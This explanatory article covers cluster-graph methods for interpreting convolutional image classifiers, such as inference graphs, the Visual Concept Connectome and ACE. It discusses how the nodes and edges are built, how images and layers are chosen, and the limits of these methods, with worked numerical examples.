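# Cluster-based graph explanations of how convolutional networks assemble class predictions across layers

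## What a cluster graph of a convolutional network shows

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images into classes such as "goldfish" or "tow truck". An image passes through a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, and the last layer gives a score for every class. The numbers in between have no obvious meaning, and there are too many to inspect one by one. A cluster graph summarises them. To build one, researchers group similar pieces of activity within each of several layers into clusters, then draw weighted links from the earlier clusters to the later ones and on to the class.

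Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, drew such a graph for the class "tow truck" in VGG16, a standard image classifier with 13 convolutional layers. Close to the input, a cluster of oriented line patterns and a cluster of brown patches both feed a cluster of green and brown oriented texture in the next layer. In the eighth layer, a cluster of wheels and a cluster of asphalt both feed a ninth-layer cluster that shows a wheel on the road. In the thirteenth layer, a cluster of tow trucks and a cluster of their surroundings (road, trees, people, the car under tow) both strongly influence the class. The researchers chose the name "wheel on the road" themselves after looking at the image patches the algorithm had grouped together.

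### From pixels to class scores

The basic operation, convolution, slides a small window of weights across the image and outputs the weighted sum of the values under the window at each position (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016, *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). The weights are the same at every position, so a window that picks out a vertical edge will do so anywhere in the image. Each window is called a filter, and the grid of numbers it outputs is a channel. A layer has many filters, often hundreds, and after the first layer each filter takes in all the channels of the previous layer. A non-linear step follows, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. Occasionally, a pooling step shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. According to *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations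 via Neural Networks* (2019), the feature-extracting part of VGG16 alternates 3 × 3 convolutions with ReLUs and has five 2 × 2 pooling steps.

The activation vector at a position on a layer's grid is the list of every channel's value at that position. Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021) call it a "spatial column" in *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*. A layer with a 14 × 14 grid and 512 channels gives 196 activation vectors for one image, each with 512 entries.

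Each vector depends on only part of the image, its receptive field. With 3 × 3 windows, a position in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels and a position in the second on 5 × 5. Pooling makes receptive fields grow faster, because neighbouring positions afterwards lie further apart in the image. For four layers of VGG16, from shallow to deep, Kowal and colleagues list receptive fields 10, 32, 80 and 176 pixels wide. For the last of four layers of ResNet50, a deeper network, they list 435 pixels, wider than the 224-pixel images the network normally takes. These figures are upper limits. Zhang and Zhu (2018) point out in their survey, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, that the region that drives an activation is smaller than the one computed from the filter sizes. The growth still makes a hierarchy possible. A vector that depends on a patch ten pixels wide can reflect a brown streak,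 but hardly a wheel with road beneath it, which needs a wider patch.

The last convolutional layer is followed by one or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. These layers produce one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class i is e^(s_i) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all classes j, where s_i is the logit for class i. Kowal and colleagues measure influence on the logit, not on the probability.

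Clustering means sorting vectors into groups whose members lie close together. In k-means, the usual algorithm, the user chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. If wheels in fifty photographs produce similar activation vectors at some layer, those vectors end up in one cluster without anyone having to define a wheel. "Similar" means close in the layer's activation space, so two patches that look alike to a person can land in different clusters.

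### What heatmaps and single-layer concepts leave out

The most familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its contribution to the class score. On a photograph of a tow truck, the heatmap might highlight a wheel. This is useful, but it does not show whether the network responded to the wheel as a dark curve, as a wheel, or as part of a larger pattern that includes the road.

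In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) separate contributions that an ordinary heatmap adds together. They grouped the activation vectors of a single goldfish image into eight clusters at an early layer of VGG16 and eight at a late layer, then divided the class score among pairs of one early and one late cluster. The image shows two fish, one above the other. The pair with the largest share covered the upper fish's body, the third-largest covered the lower fish's body, and the fifth-largest covered the upper fish's tail and fins. The second and fourth covered background. On a second image, of a tench, the top two pairs covered the fish's body, and the rest covered grass and the edge of a net. These two images show that such a separation can happen, but not how often it is this clear.

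Concept-based methods explain predictions in terms closer to human ideas than pixels are. Kim and colleagues introduced one, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in 2018. TCAV starts from example images of a user-chosen concept, such as wheels. It finds the direction in one layer's activation space that separates wheels from random images, then measures how moving in that direction changes the class score. Applied to the eighth layer of VGG16, a method of this kind could show that wheels and asphalt both count towards "tow truck", but not that they combine into "wheel on the road" one layer later, because it connects a layer only to the output. Another concept-based method, CRAFT, searches earlier layers for the parts of a concept, but Kowal and colleagues object that it doesn't quantify each part's contribution.

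*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) criticizes concept-based methods for treating concepts as "isolated and static elements" tied to particular layers. The criticism fits most of these methods, but not inference graphs or the Visual Concept Connectome, which appeared earlier and were designed to link layers.

A heatmap is probably enough for someone who only wants to know whether a classifier relies on the background. Someone who wants to correct that reliance needs more information. Kowal and colleagues argue that knowing a network uses the background is not enough, and that one would also want to know which earlier features it combines to represent the background. The deep-learning experts who helped Liu and colleagues design CNNVis, an early system of this type, similarly asked to see how low-level features combine into high-level ones.

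### Nodes, edges and three decisions

A node in a cluster graph is one cluster at one layer, and an edge is a weighted link between clusters in two layers. The last node is usually the class. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so the graph has no loops. A class graph uses many images to explain a network's predictions of one class, while an image graph explains its prediction on one image. Konforti and colleagues build both with the same procedure, changing only the set of input images. The two are easy to confuse in a published figure, but a class graph for "tow truck" can contain an asphalt node even if a particular truck is parked on grass.

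The edges also do not show how earlier clusters combine to form a later one. Konforti and colleagues and Kowal and colleagues both compute edge weights one pair of clusters at a time, so strong edges from "wheels" and from "asphalt" to "wheel on the road" do not show whether the later cluster requires both or whether either is enough.

Anyone who builds such a graph has to decide what to cluster, what an edge should measure, and which nodes to show.

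Konforti and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues cluster activation vectors, while Kowal and colleagues cluster image regions by the features a layer computes for them. In these graphs, a "wheel" node is a set of places in images. Liu and colleagues instead cluster neurons by their average activity for each class, so a node is a part of the network. A few related methods do not use clusters as nodes. The nodes in *Summit* (2019) are single channels. Mu and colleagues attach human concepts from a fixed list to the filters (21 for a handwritten-digit task and 49 for an animal task), so every node has a name from the start, but the method cannot find anything that is not on the list.

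Methods differ even more in what an edge measures. Konforti and colleagues count how often one cluster appears inside the receptive field of another. Kowal and colleagues use gradients to test whether a small change towards the earlier concept would bring the later layer's activity closer to the later concept. Xiong and colleagues give each pair of clusters a share of the class score. All three draw these different measures as a line between two pictures. Wheels in photographs mostly stand on roads, so a co-occurrence count will link asphalt to "wheel on the road" even if the later filters give asphalt no weight. A gradient is better at detecting this, but it describes only small changes around the activity that the images produce.

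The choice of which nodes to show affects the content of a cluster graph, not just its layout. For VGG16, Konforti and colleagues use 100, 200, 450 and 1,500 clusters for four layers, or 2,250 in all. Their published graph for the class "pineapple" shows only the three most influential clusters per layer, about half of one per cent of the total. They choose these by working backwards from the class, scoring the clusters in each layer by how well they account for the clusters already selected. *Summit* uses a version of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks nodes by the links leading to them. Kowal and colleagues have fewer clusters to leave out, because they start from 25 per layer and discard the small ones. In their graphs of all layers, the number of concepts peaks at around 20, some 30 to 40 per cent of the way through the network, and falls to about two at the end.

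### Why a single channel makes a poor node

Clustering needs a justification, because a convolutional network is already divided into channels connected by learned weights. A graph of those channels would need no clustering algorithm and no choice of k.

Channels and features do not match one to one. Suppose a layer has only two channels, and wheels produce the activation vector (4, 4), asphalt (4, 0) and sky (0, 4). The first channel is high for both wheels and asphalt, and the second for both wheels and sky, so neither channel alone distinguishes wheels. A node for either channel would come with a confusing mixture of example images. The vectors, however, fall into three distinct groups, one for each feature.

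Both halves of this problem occur in real networks. Zhang and Zhu describe filters in the higher layers that respond to both the head and the tail of an animal. To address this, *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (2017) and the longer *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018) present a method that splits each filter's activity into separate part patterns and gives each pattern its own node. One feature can also occupy many channels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports many distinct groups of channels that fire together in a late layer of a VGG-16 network. Kowal and colleagues use the term superposition for the case where a network stores more features than it has channels, each as a direction across several channels.

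Channels that fire together may still play different roles in a prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* traced how much each of several similarly active channels contributed to a prediction and found that the contributions differed. The network appeared to use the channels for fine distinctions. Two of them, for instance, contributed strongly to the prediction of a brown, long-haired dog. A graph that merges such channels is easier to read but no longer shows these distinctions.

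Clustering activation vectors avoids that loss because each vector keeps all its channels, but it does not undo superposition either. In the two-channel example, a patch where the road meets the sky might well produce (4, 0) + (0, 4) = (4, 4), the same vector as a wheel, and no algorithm that clusters only the vectors could separate them. k-means also assigns each vector to exactly one cluster, even if the vector combines several features. A cluster is therefore usually a better node than a channel, but it can still mix features.

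### The main methods

*SIGN* (2023) is the journal version of inference graphs and uses the same kinds of node and edge. Olah and colleagues (2018) worked on one image at a time and, according to Konforti and colleagues, used matrix factorization to split each layer's activations into groups. This technique rewrites a large table of numbers as a combination of a few patterns. According to *ConceptExplainer* (2022), NeuroCartography groups neurons in the same layer when the same images activate them.

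| Method | Year | Node | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNVis | 2016 | Cluster of neurons | Average connection weight |
| Explanatory graphs | 2017 | Part pattern within a filter | Co-activation and spatial relation |
| Grouped activations (Olah and colleagues) | 2018 | Group of activations in one image | Connection between groups in consecutive layers |
| Summit | 2019 | Channel | Influence aggregated over images |
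| NeuroCartography | 2021 | Group of neurons activated by the same images | Link between groups in different layers |
| Inference graphs / SIGN | 2021 / 2023 | Cluster of activation vectors (visual word) | Co-occurrence within the receptive field |
| Visual Concept Connectome | 2024 | Cluster of image regions (concept) | Gradient-based sensitivity (ITCAV) |
| ConceptFlow | 2025 | Predefined concept attached to a filter | Rank correlation across images |
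| Joint cluster relevance | 2026 | Cluster of one image's activation vectors | Shared relevance to the class score |

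## Choosing the images and the layers

The person building a cluster graph chooses which photographs to run through the network and which layers to read. A feature missing from the photographs cannot become a node, and the graph will not show steps that happen inside unread layers.

### The class alone, or the class and its rivals

Most of the networks Kowal and colleagues study were trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes. They build each graph from 50 photographs of one class. That is enough to capture what the photographs have in common, but not always the rarer forms. If one tow truck in fifty has an unusual design, a random set of 50 photographs will miss that design about 36 per cent of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Even when the set includes it, the design may not appear as a node in the graph, because the method discards small clusters.

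For their ImageNet networks, Konforti and colleagues use all the training photographs of the class and of its "neighboring" classes. They find the neighbours in the confusion matrix, which counts how often a network predicts each class for images of each true class. A class is a neighbour of "pineapple" if the network predicted it for even one pineapple photograph in the validation set, which consists of labelled images kept apart from training. A class whose photographs the network mistakes for pineapples is left out unless the network also mistakes a pineapple for that class.

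They did this because modelling all of ImageNet at once might take thousands of clusters per layer, too many for a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. But the rivals also affect the content of the graph. Konforti and colleagues score a visual word by taking how often it occurs where the thing to be explained is present, dividing that by how often it occurs in general, and taking the logarithm of the result. If yellow-brown texture fills 12 per cent of positions in images the network classifies as pineapples and 3 per cent of positions overall, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. If foliage fills 20 per cent of positions in both cases, it scores zero. Without images that the network assigns to other classes, the two frequencies would be equal for every word, so every word would score zero for the class node and the method could not rank them. It also matters which rivals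 are included, since yellow-brown texture will stand out less among other fruit than among playground equipment.

The Connectome avoids this problem because it compares each concept with random images from Broden, a general image dataset, instead of with other classes. But its links to the class reflect only that class's logit. A small change towards wheels might raise the logits for "tow truck" and "garbage truck" by the same amount, which would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. So a graph of tow trucks alone can show that the network uses wheels, but not that wheels help it tell tow trucks from other trucks.

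VGG-16 classified one photograph of a pineapple as a swing, and the inference graph for that photograph links the error to words for a vertical rope shape, sand and foliage. Photographs of swings had helped to form the dictionary because "swing" was among the neighbours of "pineapple". Without them, the dictionary might have had no word for a rope. For a photograph of a tractor that the network misclassified as a snowplow, Konforti and colleagues found mostly words for pale blue, grey and white backgrounds, and they conclude that the network recognises snowplows mainly by background colour. One photograph is weak evidence for that conclusion, and a class graph for "snowplow" would be a better test.

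Kowal and colleagues compare two competing classes by building a graph for each. After ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw, they checked which graph's concepts lay closer to each region of the photograph. This requires knowing the competing class in advance, and it doubles the work.

In both methods, the clusters are specific to the chosen set of images. A "wheel" node in a graph for tow trucks and a "wheel" node in a graph for tractors come from separate runs of the clustering algorithm, so they may not represent the same activity.

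### Separate images for clusters and links

Konforti and colleagues fit their clusters on training images, then estimate on validation images how often the clusters occur together. Both the network and the clusters have been fitted to the training images, and the network may respond to those images in ways that do not carry over to new photographs. Link frequencies counted on the training images could therefore look more regular than they are. Validation images give a fairer estimate, although the clusters still reflect the training images.

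The images to be explained also come from the validation set, so the graph is not tested on entirely new images. For a class graph of pineapples, Konforti and colleagues select the images that the network predicts to be pineapples, including any that show something else, whereas Kowal and colleagues start from photographs that actually show the class. The two selections could differ considerably for a class that the network often gets wrong.

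The Connectome has no such split. It forms the concepts from regions cut from the 50 photographs, then uses the same regions to measure the links between them. If 40 of the 50 tow trucks happen to stand on wet asphalt, that can affect both the concepts and the links. Building a second graph from 50 different photographs would check for this and take little compute, at least with four layers.

### Which layers to read

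| Network | Method | Layers read |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Inference graphs | First convolution of each block, four layers in total |
| VGG16 | Connectome, four layers | Convolutions 4, 7, 10 and 13 |
| VGG16 | Connectome, all layers | All 13 convolutions |
| ResNet50 | Inference graphs | Outputs of blocks 3, 7, 13 and 16 |
| ResNet50 | Connectome, four layers | Outputs of blocks 3, 7, 13 and 16 |
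| ResNet50 | Connectome, all layers | Outputs of all 16 blocks |
| ResNet20 | Inference graphs | Output of every block |

Kowal and colleagues space their four layers roughly evenly and always include the last one before the fully connected layers, to capture the concepts closest to the output. Konforti and colleagues stop earlier in VGG16. Its 13 convolutions form five blocks of two, two, three, three and three, so the first convolutions of the blocks are numbers 1, 3, 5, 8 and 11. Even if the top clusters come from number 11, two convolutions and three fully connected layers lie between them and the class. Konforti and colleagues report four modelled layers for VGG16 without saying which of the five blocks they leave out, but the tractor graphs in their supplement go up to a "Layer 5". Anyone who wants to reproduce the graphs will have to resolve this discrepancy.

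Both groups read ResNet50 at the same four points. ResNet50 is a residual network, made of blocks in which a skip connection carries the input x past the convolutions. The convolutions compute a change, F(x), and the block passes x + F(x) to the next block. Konforti and colleagues read this sum because they expect it to contain "aggregated information". If x is (5, 0), where the 5 represents a wheel, and the convolutions add (0, 3) for the road beneath it, the next block receives (5, 3), which has both. Clustering only F(x) would find the road but miss the wheel. The drawback is that the sum carries old features forward. If a block leaves the wheel almost unchanged, the graph will have a wheel node on either side of the block and a strong edge between them, even though the block has assembled nothing.

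Each of ResNet50's 16 blocks contains three convolutions, but the Connectome uses only the block's output, so "all layers" here means the outputs of the 16 blocks.

### What an edge means across a gap

In an inference graph, an edge joins clusters in consecutive modelled layers, even if the network has other layers in between. Konforti and colleagues therefore define the receptive field as all the positions in the earlier modelled layer that are used to compute one position in the later one. Between two neighbouring convolutions in VGG16, this area is 3 × 3 positions. From the fifth convolution to the eighth, with two convolutions and a pooling step in between, it is 10 × 10. The method averages over the whole area, so a patch of asphalt in one corner counts as much as one in the centre. As the gap between modelled layers widens, an edge reflects more of what tends to appear nearby and less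 of what the later filters use.

Kowal and colleagues allow any distance between the two layers, since a gradient can be computed through the layers between them. Each edge measures the combined effect of all the routes from the earlier layer to the later one, but does not show the individual routes. If the asphalt concept strengthens one intermediate feature that favours the later concept and another that works against it, the effects can cancel, and the graph will not show either feature.

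Skipping layers can also hide what a reader wants to see. The four-layer setting for VGG16 leaves out layers 8 and 9, so it shows neither side of the step from wheels and asphalt to "wheel on the road". *SIGN* found that memorization in fully connected networks was concentrated in a single middle layer. Convolutional networks may behave differently, but if one of them had such a layer, an evenly spaced selection could easily miss it.

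The choice of layers can change the graph's nodes as well as its edges. Konforti and colleagues explain in their slides that each modelled layer in an inference graph has its own clustering model, trained independently of the others. Adding a layer therefore leaves the existing clusters unchanged, and only the links on either side of the new layer have to be estimated again. The Connectome works from the top down, dividing an image into regions at the last selected layer and then subdividing those regions at each earlier selected layer in turn. Adding a layer in the middle changes the regions passed to every earlier layer, and so may change those layers' concepts too.

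### Four layers or all of them

On one NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 graphics card, a four-layer Connectome took 15 minutes on average and an all-layer one took 36 hours, which is 144 times as long for roughly three to four times as many layers. Kowal and colleagues do not break the time down, but the top-down division probably accounts for part of the increase, because each extra layer can split every region again and so create more regions for the layers below. They averaged their four-layer results over 50 classes and their all-layer results over ten. At 36 hours each, ten all-layer graphs take 15 days for a single network, and 50 would take 75 days.

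Kowal and colleagues recommend the short version as a summary and the long one for detailed study. They report that edge weights and their spread differ greatly from one layer to the next, more than a comparison across several layers would suggest. In their four-layer graphs, later concepts generally have stronger links than earlier ones, but in the all-layer graphs for VGG16, average weights fall in the later layers. They regard the two analyses as broadly consistent. Still, a reader who saw only one could misjudge where VGG16's links are strongest, and it would be unwise to compare an edge that spans three convolutions with one that spans a single convolution.

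Neither method chooses the layers automatically. Users of *GMM CNN*, the code that Konforti and colleagues released, must type in the layer names. Kowal and colleagues list the lack of a selection method as a limitation and suggest building a large graph, then trimming the least important nodes and edges. They propose ranking concepts by average path strength, which is the mean edge weight along each path from the concept to the class, averaged over all the paths. For example, a concept with two paths, one with edge weights 0.9 and 0.7 and the other with 0.3 and 0.7, scores (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65.

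They did not test this procedure, and it has some problems. The user has to compute the large graph before saving any time. Averaging can also hide a weak connection. A path with weights 1.0 and 0.1 scores 0.55, although a weight of 0.1 means that the earlier concept favours the later one in only a tenth of the image regions tested. The procedure ranks concepts, so someone would still have to decide how many a layer must lose before it is dropped. The procedure would make more sense if layers selected on one class also worked for others, since the 36 hours would then be needed only once per network.

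### A first attempt

For a first graph, four layers are the sensible default.

1. Choose a class and run the network on its validation images. Note which other classes it predicts, and how often.
2. For an inference graph, gather the training images of the class and those rivals to fit the clusters, and keep validation images for the links. For a Connectome, take about 50 images of the class, and another 50 of the main rival if the aim is to explain a confusion between the two.
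3. Pick four layers spread over the depth of the network, including the last one before the fully connected layers. In a residual network, read each block after the addition.
4. Build the graph. With *GMM CNN*, this means naming the layers, setting the number of clusters for each, training the clusters, gathering their statistics and then drawing a class graph or an image graph. The package lists TensorFlow 1.11.0 and Keras 2.2.5, so it will probably need an old software environment of its own.
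5. Look for a cluster that bears no resemblance to anything feeding into it. Add a layer or two inside that gap and build again before paying for an all-layer graph.
6. Repeat the final version with different images, and be suspicious of any node or strong edge that disappears.

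## Turning activations and image regions into clusters

Once the images and layers are chosen, inference graphs and the Connectome both group the network's activity into nodes. Either method can produce a set of patches that a reader would label "wheel". In an inference graph, these patches mark places where the network's activity was similar while it processed whole photographs, whereas in a Connectome they are pieces that produce similar activity when each one passes through the network by itself.

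### Fitting a Gaussian mixture to activation vectors

Konforti and colleagues assume that every activation vector in a layer comes from one of K sources, each of which scatters vectors around its own centre. This is a Gaussian mixture model. Source k has a centre μ_k, a covariance Σ_k that describes how widely its vectors scatter, and a weight π_k, the share of all vectors that it produces. The probability density of a vector x is

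p(x) = π_1 G(x; μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_K G(x; μ_K, Σ_K),

where G is the Gaussian density, a bell curve in as many dimensions as the layer has channels. Each source is one visual word, and the K sources together form the layer's dictionary.

All positions on the grid share a single mixture, so wheels in the lower left corner and in the centre can belong to the same word. The probability that the vector at position p belongs to word k is π_k G(x_p; μ_k, Σ_k) divided by p(x_p). To build the graph, Konforti and colleagues assign each position only its most probable word.

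They simplified the model to keep it manageable. For fully connected networks, they use a rectified Gaussian, which allows for the many exact zeros that a ReLU produces. For convolutional layers, they use ordinary Gaussians, which give some probability to negative activations even though a ReLU never outputs them. They also appear to give each word one variance per channel and ignore correlations between channels. A full covariance matrix for 512 channels would have 131,328 separate entries for every word.

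The class node needs no training because Konforti and colleagues give the network's output layer one fixed source per class, with a centre of 1 for that class and 0 for all others and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the sources have equal weights, an image always goes to the class with the highest predicted probability, because the squared distances to the centres of classes a and b differ by exactly 2(p_b − p_a). An image classified as a pineapple with probability 0.51 therefore counts as much as one with probability 0.99.

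### A worked example with three words

The two-channel layer from the earlier example produces vectors near (4, 4) for wheels, (4, 0) for asphalt and (0, 4) for sky. One photograph might give the following 4 × 4 grid, where each cell shows the activation vector and the word assigned to it.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (0, 4) sky | (0, 4) sky | (1, 4) sky | (0, 4) sky |
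| Row 2 | (0, 4) sky | (4, 4) wheel | (4, 4) wheel | (0, 4) sky |
| Row 3 | (4, 0) asphalt | (4, 4) wheel | (3, 3) wheel | (4, 0) asphalt |
| Row 4 | (4, 0) asphalt | (4, 2) asphalt | (4, 0) asphalt | (5, 0) asphalt |

Let the weights be 0.25 for wheel and 0.375 each for asphalt and sky, with a variance of 1 in both channels. The density of each word falls off as e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance to its centre. The vector (3, 3) has a squared distance of 2 to wheel and 10 to each of the others. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.25 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.092 for wheel and 0.375 × e^(−5) ≈ 0.0025 each for asphalt and sky. The vector belongs to wheel with a probability of about 95 per cent.

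The vector (4, 2), where the tyre meets the road, lies halfway between wheel and asphalt, so only the weights separate the two words. They make the probability 60 per cent for asphalt and 40 per cent for wheel. In the model, a single word produced the vector, so these figures express uncertainty about which word it was, and don't mean that the position is 40 per cent wheel. The position counts as asphalt, and the finished graph does not record the 40 per cent.

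### Training with and without labels

Konforti and colleagues start the mixture with K randomly chosen vectors as centres and with equal weights, then adjust it by gradient descent. The gradients stop at the mixture, so the network does not change. The team tried two objectives.

The generative loss uses no class labels and is the negative log-likelihood summed over all positions, −Σ log p(x_p). It is small when the centres lie close to many vectors. In the example, a vector at (4, 4) adds about 3.2 to the loss and the vector at (3, 3) adds about 4.2.

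The discriminative loss uses class labels. For each image, the method pools the word probabilities over all positions into a histogram of visual words. A linear classifier predicts the image's class from this histogram alone, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. Training adjusts the classifier and the words together.

In the example, averaging the probabilities gives a histogram of 0.27 wheel, 0.35 asphalt and 0.38 sky. Suppose there are only two classes, and the classifier multiplies these shares by 6, 2 and 0 for "tow truck" and by 0, 1 and 4 for "airliner". The scores are 2.32 and 1.87, so "tow truck" gets a probability of 0.61 and the loss is 0.49. If training shifted the centres so that (4, 2) belonged entirely to wheel, the histogram would become 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38, and the loss would fall to 0.42. Training on the class label would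 therefore move the boundary between wheel and asphalt without changing the activation vector.

Konforti and colleagues chose the discriminative loss for their published graphs because its histograms gave lower classification errors. This is reasonable for explaining how a network separates pineapples from swings, but less suited to finding out what a layer represents. For example, asphalt that appears under every kind of truck does little to reduce the loss, so it may not get a separate word. The loss also uses the true classes of the training images as labels instead of the network's predictions, so when the network gets a photograph wrong, the loss favors words that would have led to the right answer. Using the predicted classes as targets would avoid this.

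*GMM CNN* offers both objectives. If computing time allows, it is worth training with both and comparing the words, because a word that appears only under the discriminative loss may reflect the labels more than the network.

### Dictionary size and memory

The dictionaries for the ImageNet networks grow from 100 words in the shallowest of the four layers to 1,500 in the deepest. Konforti and colleagues set these sizes based on the memory of their graphics card, so the increase doesn't show that deeper layers have more features.

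The early layers probably got so few words because their grids are large and the method has to compute a probability for every word at every position. In the second block of VGG16, the grid has 112 × 112 positions, so 100 words require about 1.25 million probabilities per image. In the fifth block, with only 14 × 14 positions, 1,500 words require 294,000. Early layers could well contain more distinct patterns than 100 words can separate.

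Kowal and colleagues report that the Connectome's node counts, by contrast, fall with depth, from an average of 10.4 concepts in the first of four ResNet50 layers to 3.0 in the last. The Connectome counts whole regions within one class, while the other method counts single positions across several classes, so neither trend measures how many features a layer has.

### Superpixels in ACE

The Connectome builds on an earlier method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which finds concepts at a single layer. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) took 50 training photographs of a class and divided each into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. They divided each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 patches, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. They enlarged every patch to the network's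 input size, filled the space around it with grey, and recorded the activity in a late layer of Inception-V3, another image classifier. They then used k-means to group the patches into 25 clusters.

ACE then discards most of the patches. Fifty photographs give 7,250 patches, or 290 per cluster on average, and ACE keeps only the 40 nearest to each centre. This leaves at most 1,000 patches, about 14 per cent. ACE also keeps a cluster only if its patches come from more than half the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. These rules remove, for example, a stretch of grass that fills one photograph and appears in no other. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) argue in *CRAFT* that discarding so much material is a cause for concern.

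People find the remaining clusters coherent. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants sets of six patches, each with one from a different concept. Participants identified the odd patch 99 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for concepts labelled by hand. But ACE had already removed the least typical patches, so the test is weak evidence of how coherent the full clusters were.

Ghorbani and colleagues also found clusters that look like duplicates. One class had separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high importance. They leave open whether the network represents the three differently or whether the algorithm split a single concept.

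The choice of 25 clusters has no theoretical basis. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several clustering algorithms and preferred the results of k-means with 25 clusters. One of the other algorithms typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which then had to be merged. *ConceptExplainer*, an interactive tool that uses ACE, defaults to ten clusters.

### Top-down regions in the Connectome

For the Connectome, Kowal and colleagues keep the 25 clusters but replace the superpixels with regions drawn from the activity of the layer being explained. Superpixels follow colour regardless of the layer, so a green truck door and the hedge behind it could end up in one patch even if the network distinguishes them clearly.

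1. Run the photographs through the network and store the activation vectors at each selected layer.
2. At the last selected layer, divide each photograph into regions with maskSLIC, a form of k-means that groups nearby positions with similar vectors and stays within a given mask. The first mask covers the whole photograph.
3. Choose the number of regions by the silhouette score. For each position, a is the average distance to the other members of its region and b is the average distance to the nearest other region. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the number with the highest average wins.
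4. Enlarge the mask of each region to fit the grid of the preceding selected layer, and divide the area inside it again using that layer's vectors. Repeat down to the earliest selected layer.
5. Cut each region out of the photograph, set everything around it to zero, enlarge it to the input size and run it through the network as far as the layer where it was found. Average the output over the grid to get one vector per region.
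6. For each layer, cluster the vectors of all regions from all photographs using k-means with k = 25, then discard the small clusters.

Each remaining cluster centre is a concept, and the regions nearest to it serve as its examples.

Suppose the 4 × 4 grid above belongs to an early layer, and the next higher layer has split the photograph between rows 2 and 3. The method can then separate wheel from sky in the upper half and wheel from asphalt in the lower half. It ends up with four regions because the earlier cut runs through the wheel and no later step undoes that cut. The k-means step might still put both half-wheels into the same concept, but each enters the network as a separate half-circle on a black background.

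So an inference graph would cluster sixteen vectors from this photograph, and the Connectome would cluster four. Regions are easier to recognise than single positions, but any error in a late layer carries over to all the earlier ones.

### How pruning affects the number of concepts

ACE applies the same rules whatever layer the user picks. The Connectome has to cover many layers, which produce very different numbers of regions, so Kowal and colleagues use a sliding cutoff. They discard clusters with fewer than Y images, where

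Y = −102 + 217 / (1 + e^(−0.0004t)).

They do not define t. It is most plausibly the number of regions in the layer, because they justify the curve by the varying number of regions. If so, the "images" must be cut-out regions rather than photographs, since the cutoff can exceed 50.

On that reading, the rule is much stricter in late layers. In the last ResNet50 layer, the average region covers about 48 per cent of a photograph, so 50 photographs give roughly 100 regions. Twenty-five clusters would average four members each, but the cutoff is about nine. In the first of the four layers, the average region covers about 4 per cent, which gives roughly 1,200 regions, or 48 per cluster, with a cutoff of about 32. To be kept, a cluster must therefore be more than twice the average size in the last layer, but only two thirds of the average in the first. Some of the fall from 10.4 concepts to 3.0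 could come from the pruning rule rather than the network.

### Do the regions follow the receptive field?

To validate the segmentation, Kowal and colleagues compared their region sizes with ACE's. If the regions reflect a layer's features, they should be small where receptive fields are small and grow with depth. The table gives the average region size as a percentage of the image. ViT-b is a transformer, a network in which every position can draw on the entire image from the first layer.

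| Selected layer | ResNet50, ACE | ResNet50, Connectome | VGG16, ACE | VGG16, Connectome | ViT-b, Connectome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 23.9 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 35.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 47.9 | 2.2 | 46.8 | 54.1 |

The settings of the two methods explain most of the contrast. ACE covers each photograph three times with a total of 145 patches, so the average patch has to cover about 3/145, or 2.1 per cent, of the photograph, whatever the network does. In the Connectome, each region lies inside a region from the layer above, so regions can only get smaller towards the input. The region sizes for ResNet50 almost exactly halve from layer 4 to layer 3 and again to layer 2, as would happen if the method split every region in two. Two is the smallest number of clusters for which a silhouette score exists.

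The transformer results support the same conclusion, because the regions grow from 10 to 54 per cent even though the receptive field is the full image at every layer. For this network, Kowal and colleagues plot region size against the average distance over which positions exchange information, which is a fairer comparison. They acknowledge that they expected the growth "by design". The figures confirm that the procedure gives small patches for early layers and large ones for late layers, which helps readers, but they are weak evidence that the boundaries match what each layer responds to.

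The region sizes also do not match the receptive fields closely. A receptive field ten pixels wide covers 0.2 per cent of a 224-pixel image, but the average region in that VGG16 layer covers 3.5 per cent. This mismatch may not be an error, because a large patch of uniform road can produce similar vectors at hundreds of neighbouring positions.

### Keeping or removing the surroundings

An activation vector from a late layer can depend on most of the photograph. Two identical wheels, one on asphalt and one on grass, may therefore produce different vectors and be assigned to different visual words. To prevent this, Kowal and colleagues run each region through the network alone, so a wheel concept in a Connectome cannot contain information about the road unless the region includes some road.

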